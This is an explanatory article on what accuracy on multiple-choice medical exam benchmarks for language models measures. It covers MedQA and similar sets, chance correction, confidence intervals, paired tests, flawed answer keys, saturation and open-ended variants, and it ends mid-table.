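# Accuracy on multiple-choice medical tests of language models: what it measures, what it misses, and whether it is a sound baseline

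## What is a multiple-choice medical test of a language model, and what does its accuracy count?

A multiple-choice medical test of a language model is a fixed set of exam-style questions, each with a few answer choices. Researchers give the model every question, compare its choice with the recorded answer and report its accuracy, the share of questions on which the two match. Developers often quote accuracy first when they want to show how much medicine a model knows.

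A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Further training teaches it to respond to instructions, so people can ask it questions in ordinary language, including questions about their symptoms and medicines.

Most of the test questions come from exams for human doctors. These exams are convenient because they provide thousands of existing questions, with agreed answers and human scores to compare with the model's. But an accuracy percentage alone leaves out many decisions about the test, such as how many choices to give per question, how to ask for an answer and what to count as one.

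### One question, taken apart

MedQA is the best-known of these tests. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020), which introduced it, includes a typical example. A 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend but had unprotected sex once on a recent trip to Cancun. He has type 1 diabetes, and his mother has rheumatoid arthritis. The doctor finds no rash or sores. His urine contains white blood cells and an enzyme they release, but no bacteria grow from it in the laboratory. The model must choose the most likely cause from *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, tuberculosis and *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis.

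Researchers call the whole thing an item. The case and the question at its end are the stem. *Chlamydia trachomatis* is the answer key, and the other three choices are distractors, wrong answers that look plausible. Each distractor has some support in the stem. The mother's arthritis points towards an autoimmune disease such as lupus. Tuberculosis of the urinary tract can also produce white cells in the urine without growth on a routine culture. Syphilis fits the sexual history, but it usually starts with a sore, and this man has none. Chlamydia fits best, and Jin and colleagues support the key with a textbook passage, according to which at least a third of men with this infection have no evident signs of an inflamed urethra but generally have white cells in the urine.

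A model gets one point for picking chlamydia and none for any other answer. Lupus and syphilis both score zero, although a doctor who suspected syphilis would at least start testing for sexually transmitted infections. A lucky guess scores the same as a careful diagnosis. The model's explanation doesn't affect the score either, and Qiao Jin, a medical AI researcher, notes on a personal blog that models can pick the correct answer through flawed reasoning.

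### The main test sets

The US part of MedQA has 12,723 items in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), and evaluators score models on the 1,273 in the test portion. Jin and colleagues collected the items from real exam questions and mock tests that were free online. To stay within fair-use law, they deleted one wrong choice at random from each item, which left four, and shuffled the order of the rest. Most items describe a patient, and the average stem is about 117 words long. The items largely test textbook knowledge. Two physicians checked 100 of the US items and found enough information in 18 standard textbooks to answer 88 of them.

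*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is much larger, and its questions are much shorter, averaging about 13 words. It has 193,155 four-choice questions on 21 subjects, taken from mock tests and from two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate training, AIIMS PG and NEET PG. Everyone who sits these exams already holds a medical degree. A typical question is about which ultrasound finding is most strongly linked to an abnormal number of chromosomes in the fetus. Pal and colleagues used the mock tests for training and the real exam questions for evaluation, with 6,150 from AIIMS PG in the test set and 4,183 from NEET PG in the development set. They left out any question that needed a picture or a table. *Medmarks* (2026), a recent suite of medical tests, includes the MedMCQA test set.

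*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) takes its questions from research articles whose titles are questions, such as whether statins before coronary bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The model receives the question and the article's abstract without its conclusion, and has to answer yes, no or maybe. Two annotators, both training as physicians, labelled 1,000 of these questions, and 500 of them make up the test set. Because the abstract supplies the evidence, the task depends more on reading a study's results than on remembering medicine.

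MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a general collection of exam questions in 57 fields. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, selected six of those fields as its medical part: anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, medical genetics, professional medicine and college biology. Together they hold 1,089 four-choice test items. The content is uneven, as one professional medicine item describes a young woman with a breast lump and calls for a diagnosis, while a college medicine item is about what determines success in sport. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, judged the licensing-exam questions in MedQA to be harder than those in MMLU.

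MedBullets is the most recent of the five. It is named after a question bank for American doctors preparing for their board exams, and contains 308 clinical cases that have appeared publicly since April 2022. Each question comes in a four-choice and a five-choice version. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models on 303 of the cases, and every model scored lower on them than on MedQA.

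| Test set | Where the items come from | Choices | Items available for scoring | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US part) | US licensing exams and mock tests | 4 | 1,273 | 25% |
| MedMCQA | Indian postgraduate entrance exams | 4 | 6,150 test, 4,183 development | 25% |
| PubMedQA | Abstracts of research articles | yes, no, maybe | 500 | 33% |
| MMLU, six medical subjects | General collection of exam questions | 4 | 1,089 | 25% |
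| MedBullets | Board-preparation question bank | 4 or 5 | 308 | 25% or 20% |

Scores reported on the same test set can cover different items. The answers to the official test portion of MedMCQA are not public, so researchers can score a model on it only by submitting the model's choices to a leaderboard. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore used 1,000 items from the development portion, the same 1,000 that an earlier evaluation had used.

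### From answers to a percentage

The arithmetic is simple:

accuracy = (number of items where the model's choice matches the key) ÷ (total number of items)

In symbols, with N items, aᵢ for the model's choice on item i and kᵢ for the key:

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[aᵢ = kᵢ]

The bracket equals 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise. A model that matches the key on 1,205 of MedQA's 1,273 items scores 94.7%, the best result Nananukul and Kejriwal recorded in September 2026. Each item changes the score by a little under 0.08 percentage points.

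The scale does not really start at zero. A program that picks at random among four choices will be right a quarter of the time, which on MedQA means about 318 items. This is the chance level, and with c choices it equals 1/c. Suppose, crudely, that a model knows the answer to a share s of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected accuracy is then

s + (1 − s)/c

A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest at random would score 62.5% with four choices and 60% with five. A score of 60% with four choices would mean it knows about 47% of the answers. No real model behaves like this, since it can usually rule out a choice or two when it doesn't know the answer, which raises its score further. Still, the number of choices affects the score, so four-choice and five-choice results aren't directly comparable. The two do get mixed up. For example, Singhal and colleagues list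 MedQA as having "4-5 choices".

PubMedQA scores should be compared with 55.2%, which Jin and colleagues report for a program that always answers yes. This is higher than the 33% from random guessing among yes, no and maybe because yes is the correct answer to more than half of the questions. A score of 60% is therefore a poor result.

Nananukul and Kejriwal calculate overall accuracy by counting all 3,076 items in their four test sets equally. MedQA supplies 41% of those items and MedBullets about 10%, so a model's overall accuracy depends a good deal on how well it answers American licensing questions.

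### Getting a letter out of the model

The tester has to turn a language model's text into A, B, C or D, and there are two common ways to do it.

One way to get the model's answer is to ask for the letter straight away. The evaluator gives the model the question and the choices, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "the answer is". The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, so the evaluator can compare the probabilities of the four letters and take the highest. The other way is to let the model write out its reasoning first, then extract its choice by searching the text for a letter or adding a follow-up prompt that asks for one.

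Liévin and colleagues tried both approaches on InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. For the second, they added a cue such as "Let's think step by step", let the model write, and then prompted it for its final choice. They averaged the results over five versions of the cue. Reasoning made almost no difference on MedQA, where accuracy was 46.0% for direct answers and 46.1% with reasoning. On MedMCQA, direct answers were more accurate, at 44.0% compared with 40.4%. The gap was largest on PubMedQA, where accuracy on the same questions was 13 points higher with direct answers (73.2%) than with reasoning (59.9%).

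The score can also rise without any change to the model. Taking a majority vote over six different prompts raised the MedQA score from 46.0% to 50.0%. Voting over a larger set of twelve prompts, half of which included relevant Wikipedia passages, raised it to 53.1%. With Codex, a related model, putting five worked examples in the prompt and voting over 100 sampled answers per item gave 60.2%, just above the usual pass mark. These techniques are legitimate, but a score from a vote over 100 answers is hard to compare with a score from a single answer, and it does not show how accurate the model would be for a user who asks once.

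The models in that comparison are out of date. Current models reason step by step without a cue because their developers have trained them to, so the evaluator normally has to find the choice within a long answer. The score therefore depends more on the extraction rule. Suppose a model writes a sound paragraph about the man with painful urination, concludes that he has "chlamydial urethritis" and never states a letter. A rule that searches only for a letter marks this wrong, while one that also accepts the name of the disease marks it right. An answer that runs out of space before its conclusion scores zero under either rule, even though the model's medical knowledge is the same in all these cases.

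Evaluators can keep the prompt and settings the same for every model. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave all fourteen of their models an identical prompt and set the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, to zero. That makes the ranking fairer, though another reasonable prompt could still have produced somewhat different scores.

### How accuracy became the usual yardstick

When Jin and colleagues released MedQA in 2020, their best method answered 36.7% of the US questions correctly, not very far above chance. That left plenty of room for improvement, which was easy to show with a higher score.

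In December 2022, Singhal and colleagues at Google published MultiMedQA, which combined the multiple-choice sets MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical part of MMLU with three collections of questions from the public that call for written answers. Their model Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on MedQA, more than 17 points above the previous best. The follow-up, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* by Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023), described Med-PaLM, the medical version of Flan-PaLM, as the first model to exceed a "passing" score on such questions.

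MultiMedQA had another half, which researchers have imitated less. Singhal and colleagues considered multiple-choice accuracy robust but incomplete, so they also had clinicians rate written answers for agreement with scientific consensus, possible harm, missing content and several other qualities. The clinicians found only 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's long answers in line with the consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers written by clinicians, a gap that the exam scores did not show.

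Multiple-choice exams most likely spread because they are quick to score without experts. Jin observes that a fixed set of answers lets anyone compute accuracy without clinical experts, whereas rating free text by hand takes too long at scale. A developer can run MedQA in an afternoon and compare the result with everyone else's.

*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) reviews the test data used in the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years. Researchers relied on public test sets made from medical exams, most often MedQA, in 60% of the papers and on real hospital data in the other 40%.

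A broader systematic review covered 519 evaluations of language models in health care, published between January 2022 and February 2024. Accuracy was the primary dimension, measured in 95.4% of the studies. Comprehensiveness, meaning how complete an answer is, was the only other dimension that researchers examined often. Far fewer studies covered the rest, which included:

- fairness, bias and toxicity: 15.8%
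- robustness, meaning whether performance survives changes in the input: 14.8%
- deployment, the practical side of putting a model into service: 4.6%
- calibration and uncertainty, or whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right: 1.2%, roughly six studies

Only 5% of the studies used data from real patient care, compared with 40% among the most cited papers. The figures presumably differ because widely cited papers are unlike most publications and because the two counts cover different years.

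The 95.4% includes studies in which physicians marked a chatbot's free-text advice correct or incorrect, so it is not the share that used multiple-choice exams. In the same review, 44.5% of studies tested medical knowledge, for example with exam questions. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field*, a smaller review of 142 studies, found that 37.3% used exam questions and 56.3% relied on ratings by medical professionals. Exam accuracy is the usual measure for comparing models, but many researchers in hospitals and medical schools have used other methods.

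### What a pass means for a person

Alaa and colleagues describe a medical licensing exam as a check on the baseline knowledge a person needs before being allowed to practise, and as a proxy for readiness rather than a direct measure of it. The exam is also only one of several checks. An American doctor sits the three steps of the USMLE during medical school and early hospital training, but also needs a degree and a period of supervised practice. Before candidates are licensed, senior colleagues have watched them take histories, examine patients and make mistakes.

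The exam can therefore leave out a lot, such as whether candidates can tell when a patient is frightened or will ask for help when a case is beyond their ability, because other parts of their training cover these. A language model takes only the written exam. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the exam serves the same purpose for a model as for a person, and this seems right as a starting position. Whether models' exam scores correlate with good clinical performance is an empirical question.

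Comparisons between models and people usually rely on a few figures that Liévin and colleagues compiled and that Nananukul and Kejriwal still used in 2026. The pass mark is 60% for MedQA and 50% for MedMCQA. The "expert" score is 87% for MedQA, 90% for MedMCQA and 78% for PubMedQA. MedBullets has no published human score.

These figures are rough. The USMLE treats its three steps as separate exams, while MedQA pools questions from all of them and adds mock tests, so 60% is a rule of thumb, not an official exam result. The 90% for MedMCQA is the average mark that Pal and colleagues give for "merit candidates", the top performers in the Indian exams. It describes how strong candidates did in their own exams after months of preparation, not how practising specialists would do on the dataset's questions. The 78% that Jin and colleagues report for PubMedQA comes from one annotator, who was still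 training as a physician and had to answer without seeing the article's conclusion.

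## How precise is the score, and is there room left at the top?

In late September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal ran fourteen language models on the 3,076 questions of their four test sets, and published the results in November. They chose a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers: OpenAI, DeepSeek, Qwen, Meta, Mistral and Google. OpenAI and Qwen do not disclose the size of their larger models, so the researchers added one more model of known size from each. The table gives the percentage scores of eight of the fourteen models in the ordinary multiple-choice format, with older models and the human figures for comparison.

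| Model or reference | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | MedBullets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7 | 83.8 | 78.0 | 89.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94.4 | 82.4 | 76.0 | 87.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.0 | 81.8 | 77.8 | 88.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | 92.0 | 79.7 | 77.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.9 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 77.2 |
| MedGemma 4B | 85.5 | 73.0 | 74.8 | 69.3 |
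| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 58.4 | 77.8 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 86.1 | 73.7 | 81.2 | – |
| Codex (2022) | 60.2 | 59.7 | 78.2 | – |
| Human expert | 87 | 90 | 78 | – |
| Human pass mark | 60 | 50 | – | – |

All fourteen models passed the 60% mark on MedQA, including Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The lowest and highest scores were 27 points apart on MedQA (67.5% and 94.7%), 25 points apart on MedMCQA (58.4% and 83.8%), and only 7 points apart on PubMedQA (74.8% and 81.6%).

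MedQA scores have risen the most. Codex scored 60.2% in 2022 by taking a vote over 100 answers per question, and by 2023 GPT-4 and Google's Med-PaLM 2 both scored above 86%. Qwen 3.5 9B, which is small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines, now scores higher than both. The best MedMCQA score rose by about ten points between 2023 and 2026. PubMedQA scores have barely changed since 2022.

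*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) reports newer MedQA results for 28 model set-ups, tested on all 1,273 questions in October 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 1,233 correctly (96.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 1,232, both at a low reasoning setting.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample. Jin and colleagues could have ended up with a different 1,273 questions of the same kind, and every model would have scored slightly higher or lower on them. Statisticians estimate the size of this variation with the standard error, where p is the accuracy and N the number of items:

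standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ N)

For a model that scores 94.66% on 1,273 items, the standard error is 0.63 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 points either side of the score. The interval that Nananukul and Kejriwal report, 93.3% to 95.8%, is slightly lopsided because accuracy cannot go above 100%. The 95% means that if researchers repeated a study many times in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026, *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*).

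Qwen 3.7 Plus answered 1,205 MedQA questions correctly and DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 1,196. The difference of nine questions, or 0.7 points, is well within the interval. Scores on the smaller test sets are less precise, with intervals of about 3.4 points either side on PubMedQA and 3.5 on MedBullets. The top four models form a leading group, but their intervals overlap on every test set, so the results don't establish their order.

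Adding questions narrows the interval slowly. Its width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. Researchers could do this for MedMCQA by running all 4,183 development questions instead of a sample of 1,000, which would cut the interval from about 2.3 points on either side of the score to about 1.1.

The interval reflects only chance variation in which questions are on the test, and the set-up can affect the score much more. Llama 4 Maverick scored 89.9% on MedQA in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study and 83.8% in Freyer and colleagues' study a few weeks later. Both studies used the same questions and answer key, but the scores differ by 77 correct answers and their intervals are far from overlapping. Freyer and colleagues told the models to return only a letter in a fixed format, while Nananukul and Kejriwal let them reason first, which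 probably explains most of the gap.

Failed responses are another source of error. When Freyer and colleagues counted only the first attempt at each question, the model GLM-5 scored 89.7%. After they retried the responses that broke off or came back in an unusable form, it scored 95.0%. Neither figure is wrong, but GLM-5's place in the ranking depends on which one is used.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

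Checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap is a crude way to compare them. Both models answered the same questions, so an unusually hard set would lower both scores, and that shared effect should not count as uncertainty about which model is better. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong give evidence about which is better.

McNemar's test uses only the questions that one model answers correctly and the other gets wrong. If the two models are equally good, each of these questions is equally likely to favour either model. The test gives the probability that fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

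The same lead can therefore be strong or weak evidence that one model is better than another. Suppose one model is right on nine questions that another misses, and the second is right on none that the first misses. If a fair coin decided each of those nine questions, one model would win all nine only about 0.4% of the time, so the lead is probably real. Now suppose the first model is right on 59 questions that the second misses, and the second is right on 50 that the first misses. The lead is still nine questions, but coin flips would produce a lead at least that large, in either direction, about 44% of the time.

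Real models tend to look like the second case. Freyer and colleagues compared two "decision models", which return a probability for each answer choice instead of writing text. GPT-6 Luna Decisions answered 1,134 MedQA questions correctly and JEV answered 1,124. Luna Decisions got 70 questions right that JEV got wrong, and JEV got 60 right that Luna Decisions got wrong. This is no real evidence that either model is better.

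Freyer and colleagues ran 273 such comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 14 would look significant by chance even if all the models were equally good, so the researchers applied a stricter standard to account for the number of tests. By that standard, JEV's 3.3-point lead over Kimi K2.5 with reasoning switched off was still significant, but its 1.3-point deficit against Qwen3.8 Max was not. As a rough guide, a lead of about one point on MedQA deserves little weight unless the researchers also report a paired test.

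### Correcting for guessing

Lucky guesses also make a score look larger than it is. Turning around the earlier formula for blind guessing gives an estimate of s, the share of answers a model knows, from its accuracy a and the number of choices c:

s = (a − 1/c) ÷ (1 − 1/c)

The corrected score is 0 for a model that guesses throughout and 1 for a perfect one. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) uses the same correction to put tasks with different numbers of choices on one scale, but applies it to balanced accuracy, which gives each possible answer equal weight.

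Correcting for guessing lowers a MedQA score of 94.7% to 92.9%. An older exam rule, which takes off a third of a point for each wrong answer when there are four choices, gives the same result. Subtracting a third of the 68 wrong answers from the 1,205 right ones leaves about 1,182, or 92.9% of 1,273. Lower scores fall much further. Llama 3.1 8B drops from 67.5% to 56.6% on MedQA and from 58.4% to 44.5% on MedMCQA.

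The correction never changes the order of models on a single test, because it stretches every gap and interval by the same factor. It is useful for comparing tests, but it assumes blind guessing. When a model rules out two distractors and guesses between the other two choices, the formula counts some of its correct guesses as full knowledge.

### Wrong and disputed answer keys

Accuracy measures agreement with the answer key, and some keys are wrong. Medical students checking questions for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) found an error in a test for speech pathologists. For a question about which cranial nerve is associated with chewing, the recorded answer is the ninth. The correct answer is the fifth, which was also among the choices. The students also found a MedQA question about a skin disease that cannot be answered properly because the picture is missing.

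Nananukul and Kejriwal counted how many of their twelve main models answered each question correctly. All twelve were right on 1,448 of the 3,076 questions, or 47%, and all twelve were wrong on 107. On 94 of those 107, at least eight models chose the same answer instead of the one in the key. If the questions were simply very hard, the wrong answers should be fairly scattered.

Some of these questions, from MedMCQA, have misprints in their answer choices. Others require judgement. One PubMedQA item asks whether the Barthel index, which scores how well a patient manages everyday activities, is an adequate measure of outcome after stroke when used alone. The answer key is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no". Many of the disputed PubMedQA items depend on whether a finding with qualifications should count as "yes" or "maybe", and reasonable readers could differ on that.

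Models can agree on a wrong answer because they learn from much the same web text, so their agreement does not prove the answer key wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the answer keys of 612 questions: 107 that every model missed, 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 chosen at random from those that every model had answered correctly. They did not tell the auditor which group a question came from or how any model had answered it. The auditor chose its own answer before rating the key, and a second model then tried to defend the published key against each objection.

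| Group of questions | Audited | Doubtful keys | Of these, clearly wrong or outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 65 | 19 |
| Leading models disagree | 445 | 60 | 6 |
| Solved by all twelve models | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 125 questions with doubtful keys were ambiguous or had another answer that was equally good. Removing these questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and didn't change the ranking, except that the two DeepSeek models, which had tied, ended up 0.3 points apart. So faulty keys make the scores too low but have little effect on the ranking.

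A language model's judgment is weak evidence of whether other language models or the answer key are right, and no clinician has checked these flags. However, the result for the 60 solved questions suggests that the auditor did not flag keys at random. Of the 445 questions that separate the leading models, 60, or about one in seven, have a doubtful key, which is another reason to ignore small leads.

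For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), which introduced Google's Med-Gemini models, at least three American physicians answered each of MedQA's 1,273 test questions and checked the published key. Counting only problems that all three raters in a panel agreed on, 3.8% of the questions lacked information such as a figure or a laboratory result, 2.9% had a likely error in the key, and 0.7% had more than one correct answer. Leaving those questions out raised Med-Gemini's accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8%. Leaving out every question that a majority of raters flagged raised it to 92.9%, but removed up to a fifth of the test.

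In 2024 those errors were few compared with the questions models got wrong, but they no longer are. An error rate of 2.9% is about 37 questions, and GPT-6.1 Sol missed 40 in total, though not necessarily the same ones. A doctor who knew every right answer would be marked wrong on roughly 37 questions, so a score far above 97% would be a little suspicious. It would suggest that the model had learned the answer key, including its mistakes.

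Missing images seem to have little effect on MedQA scores. Freyer and colleagues identified 108 questions that may rely on an image. Dropping them changed no model's score by more than about one point, and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at 96.9%. Perhaps most of these questions can be answered from the text alone.

Disputes over the answer key are also concentrated in questions that models tend to get wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) selected 319 MedQA questions, and GPT-4's answers had differed from the key on 80% of them. Clinicians who did not see the key agreed with it 50.7% to 58.8% of the time, and on 97 questions neither of two clinicians chose the key's answer. Some of the disagreement may arise because they trained in Britain, where practice differs from the American standard that MedQA assumes. They had also read GPT-4's answer first, which could have swayed them. Even with these caveats, it is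 hard to treat the key as settled on questions like these.

### Which test sets still separate models

MedQA is saturated, meaning that leading models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Of the fifteen text-writing set-ups that Freyer and colleagues tested, eleven scored between 94.1% and 96.9%, and much of the remaining gap to 100% comes from questions whose answer keys are disputed. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from a half-point gain on MedQA announced in late 2026.

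MedQA remains useful for comparing small models. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison, the six larger models scored within 5.9 points of one another, while the six smaller ones ranged from 67.5% to 94.0%. A hospital that has to choose among smaller models because it must keep patient data on its own computers can still learn a lot from a difference of that size.

The best model scores 83.8% on MedMCQA, 6.2 points below the expert figure of 90%. This gap is larger than the sampling error, and wrong answer keys don't explain all of it. Removing all 48 questions that every model missed raises the best score only to 88.0%, and surely some of those questions have correct keys. Models still have room to improve, although the expert figure is only a rough target. With only 1,000 questions, MedMCQA doesn't separate the four leading models either.

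PubMedQA hardly distinguishes strong models from weak ones, even though its best score is well short of 100%. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model on the other three test sets, scored 77.8% on PubMedQA, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro with 76.0%. On 8.4% of its questions, all twelve models were wrong, the highest share of any test set. Scores have probably stalled because the remaining questions depend on how the annotators distinguished "yes" from "maybe", so more medical knowledge would not help.

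MedBullets leaves more room at the top than MedQA, since every model scored at least 5.5 points lower on it. The larger models beat the smaller ones by 13.4 points on average, and only five of its 303 questions were missed by all twelve models. But the test is so small that a few questions either way can reorder the top models.

The Japanese medical licensing exam is also saturated. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) gave four models from 2025 the 793 usable questions from two years of the exam. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.2%, GPT-5 96.3%, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1% and Grok-4 95.6%, with no significant difference between any two. However, they used a statistical test meant for separate groups of questions, although the models all answered the same ones. A paired test might have found the largest gap, 13 questions, to be significant.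 The models scored lower, from 87.2% to 93.2%, on the 133 questions that fewer than 70% of medical students had answered correctly.

### Harder successors

One response to saturation is to use harder multiple-choice questions. *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025) draws on American licensing exams, 17 specialty board exams and other sources. Zuo and colleagues selected the 2,450 questions in its text part from 26,675. They dropped any question that one of their simpler models answered correctly in all four attempts, and used records of human answers to remove those that people found easy. Two language models then reworded the questions, to make them harder to recognise from training data, and wrote extra wrong answers to bring the number of choices to ten. Finally, licensed physicians reviewed every question and corrected or deleted the faulty ones.

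MedXpertQA has ten answer choices per question, so random guessing would score 10% on average. OpenAI's o1 scored 44.7% on it in early 2025, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 with 37.8% and GPT-4o with 30.4%. An earlier version of o1 had already reached 96% on MedQA. In May 2026, the 61 models in *Medmarks* averaged about 24% on MedXpertQA, compared with 66% on MedMCQA and 78% on MedQA.

*Sage-Med* (November 2026) reports scores for individual models on both MedXpertQA and the four-choice version of MedBullets. Baichuan-M3, a large medical model, scored 30.2% on MedXpertQA and 89.3% on MedBullets, and Qwen3.5 9B scored 22.1% and 82.5%. MedXpertQA has more answer choices per question, but that explains little of the gap. After correction for guessing, Baichuan-M3 still scores about 22% on MedXpertQA and 86% on MedBullets.

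Baichuan-M3 in 2026 scored well below o1 in early 2025, so the strongest closed models of late 2026 probably score a good deal higher than any of the results above.

The low scores may also exaggerate how hard the medicine is. Zuo and colleagues kept questions because models got them wrong, and audits of the older test sets found most of the faulty answer keys among such questions. A model asked to invent plausible wrong answers as added distractors may also occasionally write a defensible one. The physicians' review should have caught many of these cases, but physicians who see the answer while reviewing a question may be more inclined to accept it than those who answer the question themselves, as the Med-Gemini raters did.

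## How much of the score is medical knowledge?

A language model can choose the right answer in three ways, all of which earn the same credit. It may use medical knowledge to work out the answer from the case. It may compare the choices and pick the one that stands out or the one left after eliminating the others. Or it may reproduce the answer to a question that was in its training data.

MedQA's case of the man with painful urination shows how the answer choices can help. A doctor who sees only the stem has to consider gonorrhoea, another common cause of such symptoms, and find a reason to rule it out. Gonorrhoea is not among the four choices, so a model given the choices needs only to prefer chlamydia to lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis. That still takes some medical knowledge, as elimination usually does, so the two ways of reaching the answer overlap and no experiment separates them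 cleanly. Researchers have instead hidden one part of the question at a time and counted how many questions models still answer correctly.

### Hiding the choices

Nananukul and Kejriwal gave their models the 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets a second time, without the answer choices, and asked them to write their own answers. They left PubMedQA out of this second test because its answers are always yes, no or maybe, so hiding the choices changes nothing. The twelve models in the main comparison averaged 82.3% with the choices and 50.9% without them. Individual models lost between 24 and 40 points.

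Without the answer choices, average accuracy fell from 88.0% to 59.3% on MedQA, from 76.3% to 40.7% on MedMCQA and from 78.0% to 49.6% on MedBullets. GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least and stayed in first place, with 65.9% across the three sets. The order changed further down, where Qwen 3.5 9B led GPT-OSS 20B by 5.9 points with the choices but trailed it by 3.4 points without them. The average lead of a developer's larger model over its smaller one grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points, partly because scores near the maximum leave little room for a gap.

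A simple program can check a letter, but it can't match "heart attack" to "myocardial infarction". Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore used a model judge, a language model that checks whether a free-text answer matches the reference. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 5, received marking rules, the question, the wording of the answer key and the tested model's answer, and returned a verdict with a short reason. In the easy cases, where an answer repeated one of the choices word for word, it accepted all 3,892 correct answers and rejected all 482 wrong ones.

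To check the harder ones, the researchers hired a licensed veterinarian to review 25 acceptances and 25 rejections. The veterinarian agreed with 49 of the 50 verdicts and rated the other borderline. In that case, the judge had accepted an answer that named DNA damage in general, while the key specified breaks in double-stranded DNA.

This is a small check by someone who doesn't treat human patients and who saw the judge's verdict and reason before giving an opinion. Still, with no errors found in 25 rejections, the true share of wrongful rejections is at most about 11%, at 95% confidence. The judge rejected about half of all answers, so correcting that many mistakes would add roughly 5.5 points to the open-ended average, and the drop would still be more than 25 points.

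The medically trained models, MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, had the two largest drops (40.0 and 37.6 points). Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that models with medical training rely more on the answer choices. That is plausible if the training included many exam questions, but the evidence is thin. On MedBullets alone, MedGemma 4B lost 28.4 points, which is about average.

The MedGemma models also wrote very little when the answer choices were removed. They used about 180 to 210 tokens per question (a token is a word or a piece of one), compared with 1,600 to 1,800 with the choices. These totals include the question itself, which averages 82 words, so without choices there was hardly any room for reasoning. Prompts with choices are longer, so the totals aren't strictly comparable, but Qwen 3.5 9B, which had the third-largest drop in score, shows the same pattern. It went from about 5,700 tokens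 per question to about 530. Some of the drop in these models' scores may therefore come from reasoning less, not from lacking medical knowledge.

### Questions that need their choices

Many exam questions can't be answered without their choices. One MedMCQA stem reads, in full, "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", and many statements about that tooth are true. Other questions ask for the exception in a list, such as the one mechanism by which bacteria in a biofilm do *not* resist antibiotics. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept all such questions in the open-ended test, where a model is likely to score zero on them however much it knows.

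*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests whether a model's answers stay the same across formats, which requires questions that work both with and without answer choices. GPT-4.1 rewrote the last sentence of each question in open-ended form and discarded any question it could not convert, for example because the question asked for an exception or a ranking, or would have several right answers. About 3,000 of MedMCQA's 4,183 development questions remained, and the researchers used 1,000 of those. They also kept 1,259 of the 1,273 MedQA questions and 895 of the 1,089 medical questions in MMLU.

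These counts give a rough estimate of how much of the drop from 82.3% to 50.9% comes from unanswerable questions. Suppose that 28% of Nananukul and Kejriwal's MedMCQA questions have no single answer without their choices, the same share that GPT-4.1 discarded. If the models got the usual 76% of these right with the choices and none without them, these questions would account for about 8 of the 31 points. On MedQA, though, GPT-4.1 discarded only about 1% of the questions and Nananukul and Kejriwal's models still lost almost 29 points, so most of that loss must have another cause.

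One possible explanation is that each response is graded against a single reference answer. In an example from Cocchieri and colleagues, GPT-5-mini recommended antihistamine eye drops for a patient with an eye allergy and named olopatadine. The reference answer was ketotifen, a different drug of the same type. A judge comparing the two could reasonably mark olopatadine wrong, although a doctor might prescribe either.

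Cocchieri and colleagues avoided this by using two models as judges. The first, Qwen3-32B, was given all four choices and picked the one closest to the tested model's answer. The answer counted as correct if that choice was the key. When no choice fitted, a second judge decided whether the answer was a valid alternative. The second judge was usually Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-5-mini was used when Gemini was being tested. The table gives average accuracy over MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical part of MMLU.

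| Model | With choices | Without choices | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
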